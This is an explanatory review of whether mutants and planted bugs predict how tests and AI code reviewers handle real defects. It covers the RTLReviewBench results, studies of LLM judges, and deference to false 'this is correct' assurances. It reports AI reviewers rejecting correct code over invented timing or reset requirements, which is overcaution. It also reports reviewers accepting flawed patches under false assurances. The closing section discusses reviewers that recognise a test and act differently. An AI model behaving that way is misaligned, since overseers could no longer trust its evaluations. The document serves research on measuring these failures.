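| Numerical error, such as an overflow | 4 |
| The program broke a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
| One specific value was wrong | 3 |

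In one of the numerical faults, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. If the product is too large to store, it can come out as zero even though neither number is.

A collection of defects planted by fixed rules will therefore contain few faulty algorithms, however many mutants the tool produces. Changing a requirement and rewriting the program to match could supply some. The true share of uncoupled faults may differ from this estimate, because the researchers included only known faults that an automated test could reproduce, all in well-tested programs.

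Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. A suite that detected the real fault tended to have a higher mutation score than one that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. In four of the five programs, the mutation score predicted fault detection significantly better than the share of statements a suite ran.

### The effect of test-suite size

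A large test suite usually kills more mutants and finds more faults than a small one because it contains more tests. The two would rise together even if killing mutants had no particular connection with finding faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues therefore compared suites of the same size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They used 231 of the Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 faults from four C programs.

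Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the test suites varied in size, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when every suite was the same size. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

Yet suites with very high mutation scores were better at finding faults. The researchers compared the top tenth of suites, ranked by mutation score, with all suites of the same size. On average, the top suites' chance of detecting the fault was 11 percentage points higher for the Java faults and 46 points higher for the C faults. The improvement was not significant for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults.

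The explanation seems to be that only a few mutants matter for any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues measured how closely the set of tests that kill a mutant matches the set that detects the real fault. For half of the faults, the closest mutant scored at least 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 1 per cent of all mutants behaved like the fault. The mutation score counts every mutant equally, so it mostly reflects mutants that are unrelated to the fault. Test suites with the highest scores are more likely to have killed the few mutants that behave like it.

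Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* that only 2 per cent of the mutants that tests could kill were likely to lead a tester to a test that reveals the real fault. A deference study that uses a few randomly chosen mutants is therefore unlikely to include any that behave like a given real fault.

These results support using mutants to improve tests more than using them as substitutes for real faults. The effort of trying to kill mutants helps testers write better tests, even if most of the mutants are irrelevant. Papadakis and colleagues consider mutants relatively unreliable as substitutes for real faults in controlled experiments, and a deference study is a controlled experiment.

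### Redundant mutants

A mutation score can also mislead because many mutants are *redundant*. A mutant is redundant if every test that kills a particular other mutant is certain to kill it too. In *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin*, Parsai and Demeyer (2017) give the example of a Java function that multiplies two integers by repeated addition, first reversing the sign of both if the second is negative.

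Two of their eight mutants are equivalent, which leaves six that a test can kill. Multiplying 3 by 4 kills four of the six, for a mutation score of 67 per cent, but never runs the code for negative numbers, which contains the two surviving mutants. Multiplying 3 by −4 kills all six, so a tester needs to keep only one of the two survivors, and the other five mutants are redundant. If only that one mutant is counted, the score for multiplying 3 by 4 falls from 67 per cent to zero.

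In a 2016 paper cited by Parsai and Demeyer, Papadakis, Henard and colleagues warned that redundant mutants inflate a testing technique's apparent ability to detect faults. The inflation can be large because redundant mutants are common. In the five Java programs that Just and colleagues used, existing tests killed 245,767 mutants from another tool, but removing the redundant ones left only 21,738, about 9 per cent.

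Those figures come from Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*. They studied *test-case prioritisation*, which means ordering tests to reveal faults as early as possible. They tried eight techniques on the 357 real faults and on more than 35,000 mutants. On average, the techniques appeared about 20 per cent better on mutants than on real faults. After the researchers removed redundant and trivial mutants, the techniques appeared about 3 per cent worse on the remaining mutants than on real faults.

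Removing these mutants corrected most of the average error, but in some programs the technique that did best on mutants might still not be the best on real faults. Luo and colleagues suggest that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are, which would favour some test orders over others. A comparison of AI reviewers could likewise rank them incorrectly even if the planted defects had about the right average difficulty.

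### Looking alike and behaving alike

Mutants do not look much like real faults. Gopinath and colleagues collected the revision histories of more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. They trained a classifier to identify bug fixes, then counted the tokens (words and symbols) each fix added or removed. A typical fix involved three or four tokens, whereas most mutation operators alter only one.

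Even among small fixes confined to one place, between 64 and 80 per cent, depending on the language, matched none of the traditional mutation operators. Swapping one arithmetic, logical or comparison operator for another, as many mutation tools do, accounted for less than 1 per cent of these fixes in every language. An earlier study by DeMillo and a colleague found that 21 per cent of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were simple faults involving a single token.

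The comparison is imperfect because the classifier was right only about 79 per cent of the time, so some of the "bug fixes" were other kinds of change. But among fixes the researchers had identified by hand, the average change was even larger, at about 7 to 11 tokens. A fix can also be larger than the fault, since a developer may rewrite a whole line to correct a one-character mistake.

Gopinath and colleagues worry that this difference could undermine coupling. Tests that catch simple errors might catch 90 per cent of all possible complex errors, but real faults could be concentrated in the other 10 per cent. They also accept the main argument for mutants, which is that the difference doesn't matter if test suites that kill mutants detect real faults in practice.

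The courier example shows how that can happen. The `>= 11` mutant changes one number and the misread discount changes the whole calculation, yet every test that kills the mutant also exposes the fault. Two edits can also look almost the same but behave differently. Changing `>= 10` to `> 9` does not change the function's behavior, while changing it to `> 10` removes the discount from shipments of exactly ten parcels.

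*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* observes that many methods for planting more realistic faults rely on syntactic measures, such as the number of tokens changed, instead of semantic ones, which compare how programs behave. These methods may reproduce some real faults exactly, but that does not show that the faults they plant are suitable for assessing tests.

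Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, judge the realism of mutants by their behaviour. Deep learning produces programs by training a network on data, and a tester can plant a fault before or after training. Before training, the tester can change the data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some examples. Once the network is trained, the tester can alter it directly, for example by changing some of its numerical weights.

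The researchers use two measures of realism. *Coupling strength* is the share of mutant-killing inputs that also expose the real fault. The second measure divides the number of inputs that both kill the mutant and expose the fault by the number that do either. In the courier example, the `>= 11` mutant has a coupling strength of 1, because the only test that kills it also exposes the misread discount. It scores 0.5 on the second measure, because the twelve-parcel test exposes the fault without killing the mutant. The deleted `total += 4` scores 0.5 on both. Training involves chance, so Ahmed and colleagues train every version several times and use the probability that an input kills a mutant.

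A study using real faults from four public collections found that mutants planted before training were more strongly coupled to real faults, and behaved more like them, than mutants planted after training. One plausible reason is that developers' own mistakes also enter before training. The drawback is that the network must be trained again for each such mutant. In two studies the paper cites, planting faults after training was about 61 and 150 times faster.

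Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) argue in *Mutation Analysis* that mutants also have an advantage over hand-planted bugs and collections of past bugs for evaluating *fuzzers*, tools that run a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. They say that engineers who plant bugs by hand have preconceptions about what bugs look like and where they occur, and that collections of past bugs favour tools that find the kinds of bug we already know how to detect. A mutation tool applies every rule wherever it fits, so in their view it avoids both biases.

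Two of its three authors had also written the sceptical study of bug fixes. The two positions are compatible, because mutants may be a fair way to compare test suites even if they don't look like real bugs. But the choice of mutation rules introduces bias, since 95 of the 357 real faults that Just and colleagues studied were not coupled to any mutant generated by the commonly used rules.

### Running code and reading it

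A test responds only to what a program does. If a programmer renames a variable, deletes a comment or moves some lines into another function without changing the program's behaviour, a test of that behaviour will give the same result. A reviewer relies on the names, comments and layout of the code as well as its logic, and often never sees it run. Two defects that the same test exposes can therefore be very different to read, as some of the defects in `shipment_price` show:

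| Defect | Shipments that expose it | What a reader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| `total += 4` deleted | Any accepted shipment with at least one parcel | No line charges the basic price |
| `>= 11` instead of `>= 10` | Exactly ten parcels, all accepted | The comment just above says ten |
| Discount only from the tenth parcel on | Ten parcels or more, all accepted | The specification discounts the whole shipment |
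| Weight check moved out of the loop with `max` | An empty shipment | `max` fails when there are no parcels |

A test can expose the misread discount more easily than the `>= 11` mutant, because any accepted shipment of ten or more parcels reveals it. A reader would probably find the mutant more easily, because the code contradicts the comment above it. The developer who misread the discount would have written a comment that agreed with the code, so a reviewer would have to check the specification to see that both were wrong.

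Deleting the comment would make the mutant harder to spot but wouldn't change any test results, so the mutant would still be coupled to the same faults. Coupling therefore doesn't measure how visible a defect is, and evidence that mutants are valid for evaluating tests doesn't establish that they are valid for evaluating reviewers.

A tester also can't assume that mutants are always easier to notice than real faults. A careful reader may miss one wrong digit in a long file even if it breaks dozens of tests. Some real faults that are coupled to no mutant may be easy to see. In one of Just and colleagues' 63 cases, the program called `getPct` where it should have called `getCumPct`. A reader who knew that the result should be a cumulative percentage could spot this from the name alone.

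Removing redundant mutants can cause a similar problem. In Parsai and Demeyer's multiplication function, one mutant makes the loop count down instead of up, and another reverses the check for a negative number. The same inputs kill both, so a tester evaluating tests can discard either one. But they are different mistakes to someone reading the code, and the discarded one may be harder to notice.

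Testing researchers still select mutants by how tests respond to them. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis planted mutants in 145 past changes to three Python projects. They kept a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it and a test written by a language model caught it. These conditions suit their study of whether automatically generated tests catch such faults or treat the faulty behaviour as correct. They show that a defect is subtle enough to escape the project's tests and that it changes the program's behaviour, but not whether a reviewer would notice it.

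How a defect looks matters little to a test but may matter a great deal to a reviewer. Gopinath and colleagues' finding that most small fixes match no mutation operator is therefore more worrying for a study of reviewers than for a study of tests. Counting tokens does not solve the problem, because a one-token mistake can be glaring or almost invisible depending on the surrounding code.

To show that mutants are valid for reviewers, researchers would have to give the same reviewers both mutants and real faults, and check whether those who catch more of one also catch more of the other. A deference study also needs to check that an assurance affects verdicts on both kinds of defect to a similar degree. The effects may differ because the same shift in a reviewer's willingness to approve code changes verdicts on hard bugs far more than on obvious ones. If a reviewer almost always spots a mutant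 but misses the real fault coupled to it half the time, an experiment with the mutant would show almost no deference, even though the same false assurance would lead the reviewer to approve the real fault much more often.

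## Whether planted defects predict how AI reviewers handle real ones

One study, *RTLReviewBench* (November 2026), has tested the same AI reviewers on mutants and natural defects in identical designs, though only in hardware, using descriptions of digital circuits. The reviewers missed natural defects about three times as often as mutants. Studies of ordinary software report much higher miss rates for natural defects, but they also differ in the code, the task and the scoring.

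### Two kinds of bug in the same circuits

Engineers describe circuits as text, in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator runs the text to show what the circuit would do. The benchmark has 114 matched pairs of *modules*, which are circuit descriptions with named inputs and outputs, here 6 to 134 lines long. In 97 pairs the defect is natural, meaning that a model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family made it while trying to write a correct module. Engineers planted the defects in the other 17 pairs by hand. Simulation confirmed that the correct module in each pair passes its tests and the defective one fails.

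A reviewer receives the specification and one module, has no simulator, and judges whether the module is correct or buggy. The last two columns of the table cover 42 designs that have both a natural defect and a mutant.

| Reviewer | Defective accepted, of 114 | Correct rejected, of 114 | Natural defects missed, of 42 | Mutants missed, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
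| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| All twelve | 59 | 325 | 28 | 9 |

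The reviewers rejected correct modules more than five times as often as they accepted defective ones. In many of these rejections, the reviewer misapplied a Verilog rule, invented a requirement about timing or resets, or called a legal construct illegal. All 12 reviewers rejected one supposedly correct module, and they were probably right, because the module contradicts a table in its specification.

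In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) made the mutants by applying fixed rules to correct modules, such as exchanging `+` and `-`, or `==` and `!=`. They also collected the Qwen failures. On the 42 shared designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural defects (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8 per cent). They rejected 22 per cent of the correct modules in one set of runs and 21 per cent of the same modules in the other, a difference that reflects only variation between runs. Pooled across reviewers, d′ is about 2.4 for natural defects and 2.9 for mutants.

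Ten of the 12 reviewers missed more natural defects than mutants. Llama made nearly a third of the natural misses and almost half of the mutant misses, but the gap remains without it, with 19 natural misses and 5 mutant misses. The size of the gap is less certain because the 504 verdicts cover only 42 designs, and one difficult bug can cause up to 12 misses. The paper's significance test treats the verdicts as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

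The gap also depends on the mutation rule. In the full set of 50 mutants, 6 of the 10 misses came from a rule that swaps the two outcomes of a condition. This rule could make the courier's function charge the extra 3 euros for light parcels instead of heavy ones. The reviewers missed 5 per cent of the mutants made with this rule, close to the rate for natural defects, and under 1 per cent of the others. A benchmark built with this rule alone might have shown almost no gap.

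### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

In six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the "defective" module contained no logic error and failed its tests only because of how the simulator works. Three included an instruction that delayed the output past the moment the test read it. The other three differed from the reference only in the circuit's first instant. Reviewers accepted the six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and those 59 acceptances were half of the 118 apparent misses. Removing the six pairs lowered the pooled false acceptance rate from 8.2 to 4.3 per cent.

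All six were in the natural set. The hand check covered only modules whose output rarely differed from the reference, so similar mistakes may remain in that set, and any that do would exaggerate the gap between natural defects and mutants. If ten reviewers accepted a single overlooked module, it would account for ten of the 28 misses.

Zhu and Ranawat had GPT-5.5 repair mutants, then checked the repairs with both simulation and a formal method that tries to prove two circuits equivalent. On 79 mutants, simulation counted 60 successful repairs when the model had only an error report and 51 when it also had the specification. The formal method counted 71 and 78. The specification had helped, but simulation made it look harmful, mostly because of how the simulation treated resets and the first clock cycle.

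Reviewers can also reject a defective module for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* used two models to check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections, with a third to settle disagreements. About 94 per cent named the real defect. Llama rejected 74 per cent of the defective modules but gave the right reason for only 41 per cent. When one module had a faulty reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected it over a legal construct and didn't mention the reset. A person reviewed the 50 explanations that the checking models had marked as false claims and agreed on 48.

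A reviewer that rejects readily will catch most natural defects and most mutants, which hides any difference in how easy the two kinds are to detect. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 54 per cent of correct modules and missed under 3 per cent of defective ones. When prompted to trace the circuit's behaviour before giving a verdict, it rejected only 18 per cent of correct modules but missed 14 per cent of defective ones. Its low miss rate under the original prompt therefore depended heavily on its readiness to reject. The comparison with mutants used only that original prompt, so the gap between mutants and natural defects might be larger for a reviewer that rejects less readily.

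These results also come from small modules, and those on the 42 shared designs come from the mistakes of one family of models. Human engineers and newer models may make mistakes that are easier or harder to see.

### Higher miss rates in ordinary software

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found a much larger gap with older models. They asked eight models to judge Java and Python functions, and used test suites to decide which were correct. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50 per cent of the wrong Java functions and 35 per cent of the wrong Python ones.

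They then made one random mutant of each of 332 correct functions. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo each rejected at least 88 per cent of the mutants in every language, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97 per cent of the Python mutants.

This comparison favours the mutants, because both judges had already accepted all 332 originals as correct. The mutants therefore came from functions the judges could probably follow, whereas the naturally wrong functions came from the whole collection. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong acceptances by all eight models and attributed 32 per cent to missing information about the surrounding code and 27 per cent to ambiguous requirements. Neither problem is likely to affect a mutant of a function that the judge has already understood.

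GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21 per cent of harmless rewrites of the same functions in Java and 36 per cent in Python, so it may have rejected some mutants without detecting the fault.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report an even wider gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.847 on 100 small changes containing mutants and 0.066 on 50 real *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that developers propose for a project. But the median real change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 lines for the mutants. Kumar and colleagues also labelled the real bugs automatically, using the blocks that each fix changed or removed. If a developer tidied some code while fixing a bug, the labels could count the tidying as another bug. The comparison therefore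 can't show how much of the drop comes from the bugs themselves.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied plausible-but-wrong patches, which pass a benchmark's tests but fail stronger ones. They labelled 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, the web framework, as wrong (55) or correct (35), based mainly on the SWE-ABS tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project and run code.

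Every setting accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong patches. Opus at high effort accepted the fewest, and Haiku at low effort accepted 78 per cent. The nine settings rejected between 6 and 20 per cent of the correct patches, so these reviewers erred towards approval, unlike those in *RTLReviewBench*. Haiku 5.5, which both studies tested, missed 3.5 per cent of the defective hardware modules when run without extended thinking, but accepted between 51 and 78 per cent of the wrong patches.

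Some of the accepted patches may not be wrong. For 32 of the 55 patches, the failing test may check behaviour that isn't required by the issue the patch was meant to resolve. The issue clearly requires the tested behaviour for only 6, and the rest are unclear or have no failing test. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 but only 1 of the 6. However, Opus itself sorted the patches into these groups after the main results were known, and 6 patches are too few to give a reliable miss rate.

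For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that developers had eventually fixed and used each project's history to find the pull requests that introduced them. They tested nine review systems on 174 of these pull requests. Each system commented freely, and a model judged whether any comment identified the known bug. The two best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Both wrote a review, looked for what they had missed and then revised the review. When three judges scored the same comments from the GPT-5-mini system, its detection rate ranged from 28 to 37 per cent.

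The studies differ too much for a direct comparison of their miss rates:

| Study | What the reviewer sees | Where the defects come from | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RTLReviewBench* | One short module | Mostly models' failed attempts | 0 to 4% for 11 reviewers, 26% for Llama |
| Crupi and colleagues | One function | Mostly models' failed attempts | 35 to 50% for GPT-4-turbo |
| Shen and colleagues | One patch and the whole project | Agents' patches that passed the original tests | 45 to 78% |
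| Pereira and colleagues | One pull request | Bugs that developers merged and later fixed | About 67% for the best systems |

A reviewer that rejected everything would miss nothing in the first three studies, but in the fourth it would have to name the bug to avoid a miss. The studies also selected their defects differently. Shen and colleagues' patches had passed a set of tests, which removed many obvious faults. Developers had merged the pull requests in *CR-Bench-v2* with the bugs still in them, although a model then excluded bugs it classified as impossible to prevent through careful review. Each miss rate therefore depends on how the researchers chose the defects as well as how good the reviewers are.

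### Hard to see, harmful or common

Planted defects can represent natural ones in how hard they are to see, how much harm they do, and how common each type is. The comparison on 42 hardware designs covers only the first. Coupling concerns tests and does not establish any of the three. Planted defects are not always easier to see than natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, people found the inserted bugs harder to see than the natural ones.

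More harmful bugs may be easier to find. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best GPT-5.2 system found 46 per cent of the bugs labelled high severity and 27 per cent of those labelled medium. The GPT-5-mini system found 49 and 26 per cent, while systems built on two smaller models showed no clear difference. A test with only severe planted bugs could therefore make some reviewers look better than they would on a normal mix of bugs.

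A tester can correct for how common each type is by *reweighting*. This means measuring the miss rate separately for each type of planted defect, then averaging the rates according to how common each type is among natural defects:

expected miss rate = sum over all types of (share of natural defects × miss rate for that type)

The following figures are invented. The reviewer and its miss rate for each type stay the same, and only the mixture changes.

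| Type of defect | Miss rate | Share in the planted set | Share in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token mutant | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Logic bug | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| Omission | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **2.4%** | **20.8%** |

The reviewer would miss 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 per cent of the planted defects and 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 45 = 20.8 per cent of the defects in real work, almost nine times as large a share.

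Reweighting cannot supply a miss rate for a defect type that nobody planted, so the tester needs to plant omissions, and enough of them to estimate their miss rate precisely. If the tester plants 20 and the reviewer misses 9, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 26 to 66 per cent. The overall estimate could then lie anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent, even if the other figures were exact. It therefore makes sense to plant a larger share of the types that reviewers often miss than occurs naturally.

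The right mix of defect types depends on who wrote the code. In Guo and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of GPT-5.4's defective patches left out something the issue required, but fewer than a tenth of Peng and colleagues' mutants left out a feature. If three-quarters of the natural defects were omissions and the rest were logic bugs, the hypothetical reviewer would miss about 35 per cent of them.

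Reweighting also assumes that planted and natural defects of the same type are equally hard to see. This is less likely to be true when the types are broad. For example, a "one-token mutant" type would combine swapped operators, which the hardware reviewers almost always caught, with other small edits that they caught less often. To estimate harm instead of a miss rate, the tester can also multiply each type's contribution by the average harm from missing a defect of that type.

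### What collections of real bugs leave out

Natural defects are an imperfect standard too. A collection may lack faults that appear only in rare cases because nobody has found them yet. A tester who understands the program can plant faults of that kind.

Natural defects also have more disputed labels. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches, they relabeled 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. A tester who plants a defect by violating a particular sentence of the specification can point to that sentence if the label is disputed.

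Public bugs may also be in a model's training data. Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67 per cent of the changed lines that did not appear in the issue. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced all of them.

Remembering the fix did not seem to help Opus review the patches. The table gives the share of wrong patches it accepted:

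| Effort | Whole fix recalled | Part of the fix recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

Opus may have compared each patch with the fix it recalled and accepted those that looked similar. The recalled issues may also have been harder to review, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the miss rates might differ for new, private code.

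Planting a defect does not solve this problem if the original program is public. Each mutant in *RTLReviewBench* is a published reference module with a small change, and models may have seen the original in training. A reviewer that has memorized the original could spot the change without working out what the circuit does. Memorization would help less with the natural defects, which are in modules that Qwen wrote in its own way. This might explain part of the gap between 28 misses and 9. Testers can avoid the problem by planting defects in unpublished code.

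### Whether the effect of an assurance carries over

A deference study needs planted defects to produce the same change in verdicts as real ones, but the miss rates don't have to match. We can use the invented reviewer to check whether the change carries over to real defects better than the miss rate does. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the assurance "this is correct" raises *c*, the reviewer's leaning towards approval, by 0.49 for every type of defect.

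| Defects | Missed with no claim | Missed with the assurance | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token mutants | 2% | 5.9% | 3.9 |
| Logic bugs | 6% | 14.4% | 8.4 |
| Omissions | 45% | 64.2% | 19.2 |
| Planted set (90/10/0) | 2.4% | 6.7% | 4.3 |
| Real work (20/40/40) | 20.8% | 32.6% | 11.8 |

Changing the mixture of defect types makes the miss rate almost nine times as large but the deference shift less than three times as large. The planted set therefore predicts the shift better than it predicts the miss rate, though it still understates the shift by nearly two-thirds. Reweighting would correct this if the tester had measured the shift for omissions. The planted set would predict the change in c exactly, but only because the example assumes that this change is the same for every defect type.

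An assurance might change a reviewer's leaning more when the bug is hard to see, because a reviewer that can't settle the question from the code has more reason to rely on the developer's word. Zhao and colleagues' judge also followed notes more on hard pairs than on easy ones, although a constant change in leaning could produce some of that difference. If the assurance raised c by 0.9 for omissions and by 0.49 for the other types, the shift for omissions would be 33 points and the overall shift about 17. Deference would still shrink for bugs so obscure that the reviewer almost never catches them.

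Assurances could also affect whether a reviewer rejects a patch after noticing a real bug. Shen and colleagues' reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewers may have accepted these patches because they judged the defect minor or outside the issue. An assurance might sway such a decision more easily than it could make a reviewer overlook a swapped operator. Shen and colleagues did not test this, but they plan a study that varies a note from the patch's author.

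The 42 hardware designs would allow a direct test. Each has a correct module, a mutant and a natural defect, so a tester could add the same true and false claims to all three and compare the changes in c. The reviewers catch more than 94 per cent of both kinds of defect, so measuring the difference well would take many more designs, or harder ones.

### Reviewers that recognise a test

A model may also review code differently if it recognises that the task is a test. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes some crude bugs that GPT-4 wrote for the DebugBench collection. One program contained a variable with the value "bug introduction", and another had the comment "Here is the bug". Such clues reveal the defect and suggest that somebody planted it as a test.

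A reviewer that suspects it is being tested has good reason to distrust a note saying that the code is correct. It may then resist false assurances in the study that it would accept in real reviews, in which case the study would understate deference. Suspicion could also make the reviewer reject more correct programs, which the matched pairs would reveal.

A model may still recognise that it is being tested when the defects are natural. If it remembers the fix for a well-known Django issue, it may also recognise the benchmark that uses that issue. Qi and colleagues found that two models could hardly tell planted patches from historical ones. But a model may still recognise a test from how the task is presented, because an isolated function with a request for a one-word verdict does not look much like ordinary code review.

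To check whether suspecting a test changes the reviewer's behaviour, a tester can show the model the same review requests in separate sessions and ask how likely each is to be a test. If the deference shift is much smaller for the requests the model rates most likely to be tests, the study probably understates deference in real work. The comparison should use defects of similar difficulty, because glaring bugs may look like tests and also leave little room for deference. The tester can also search the reviewer's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.
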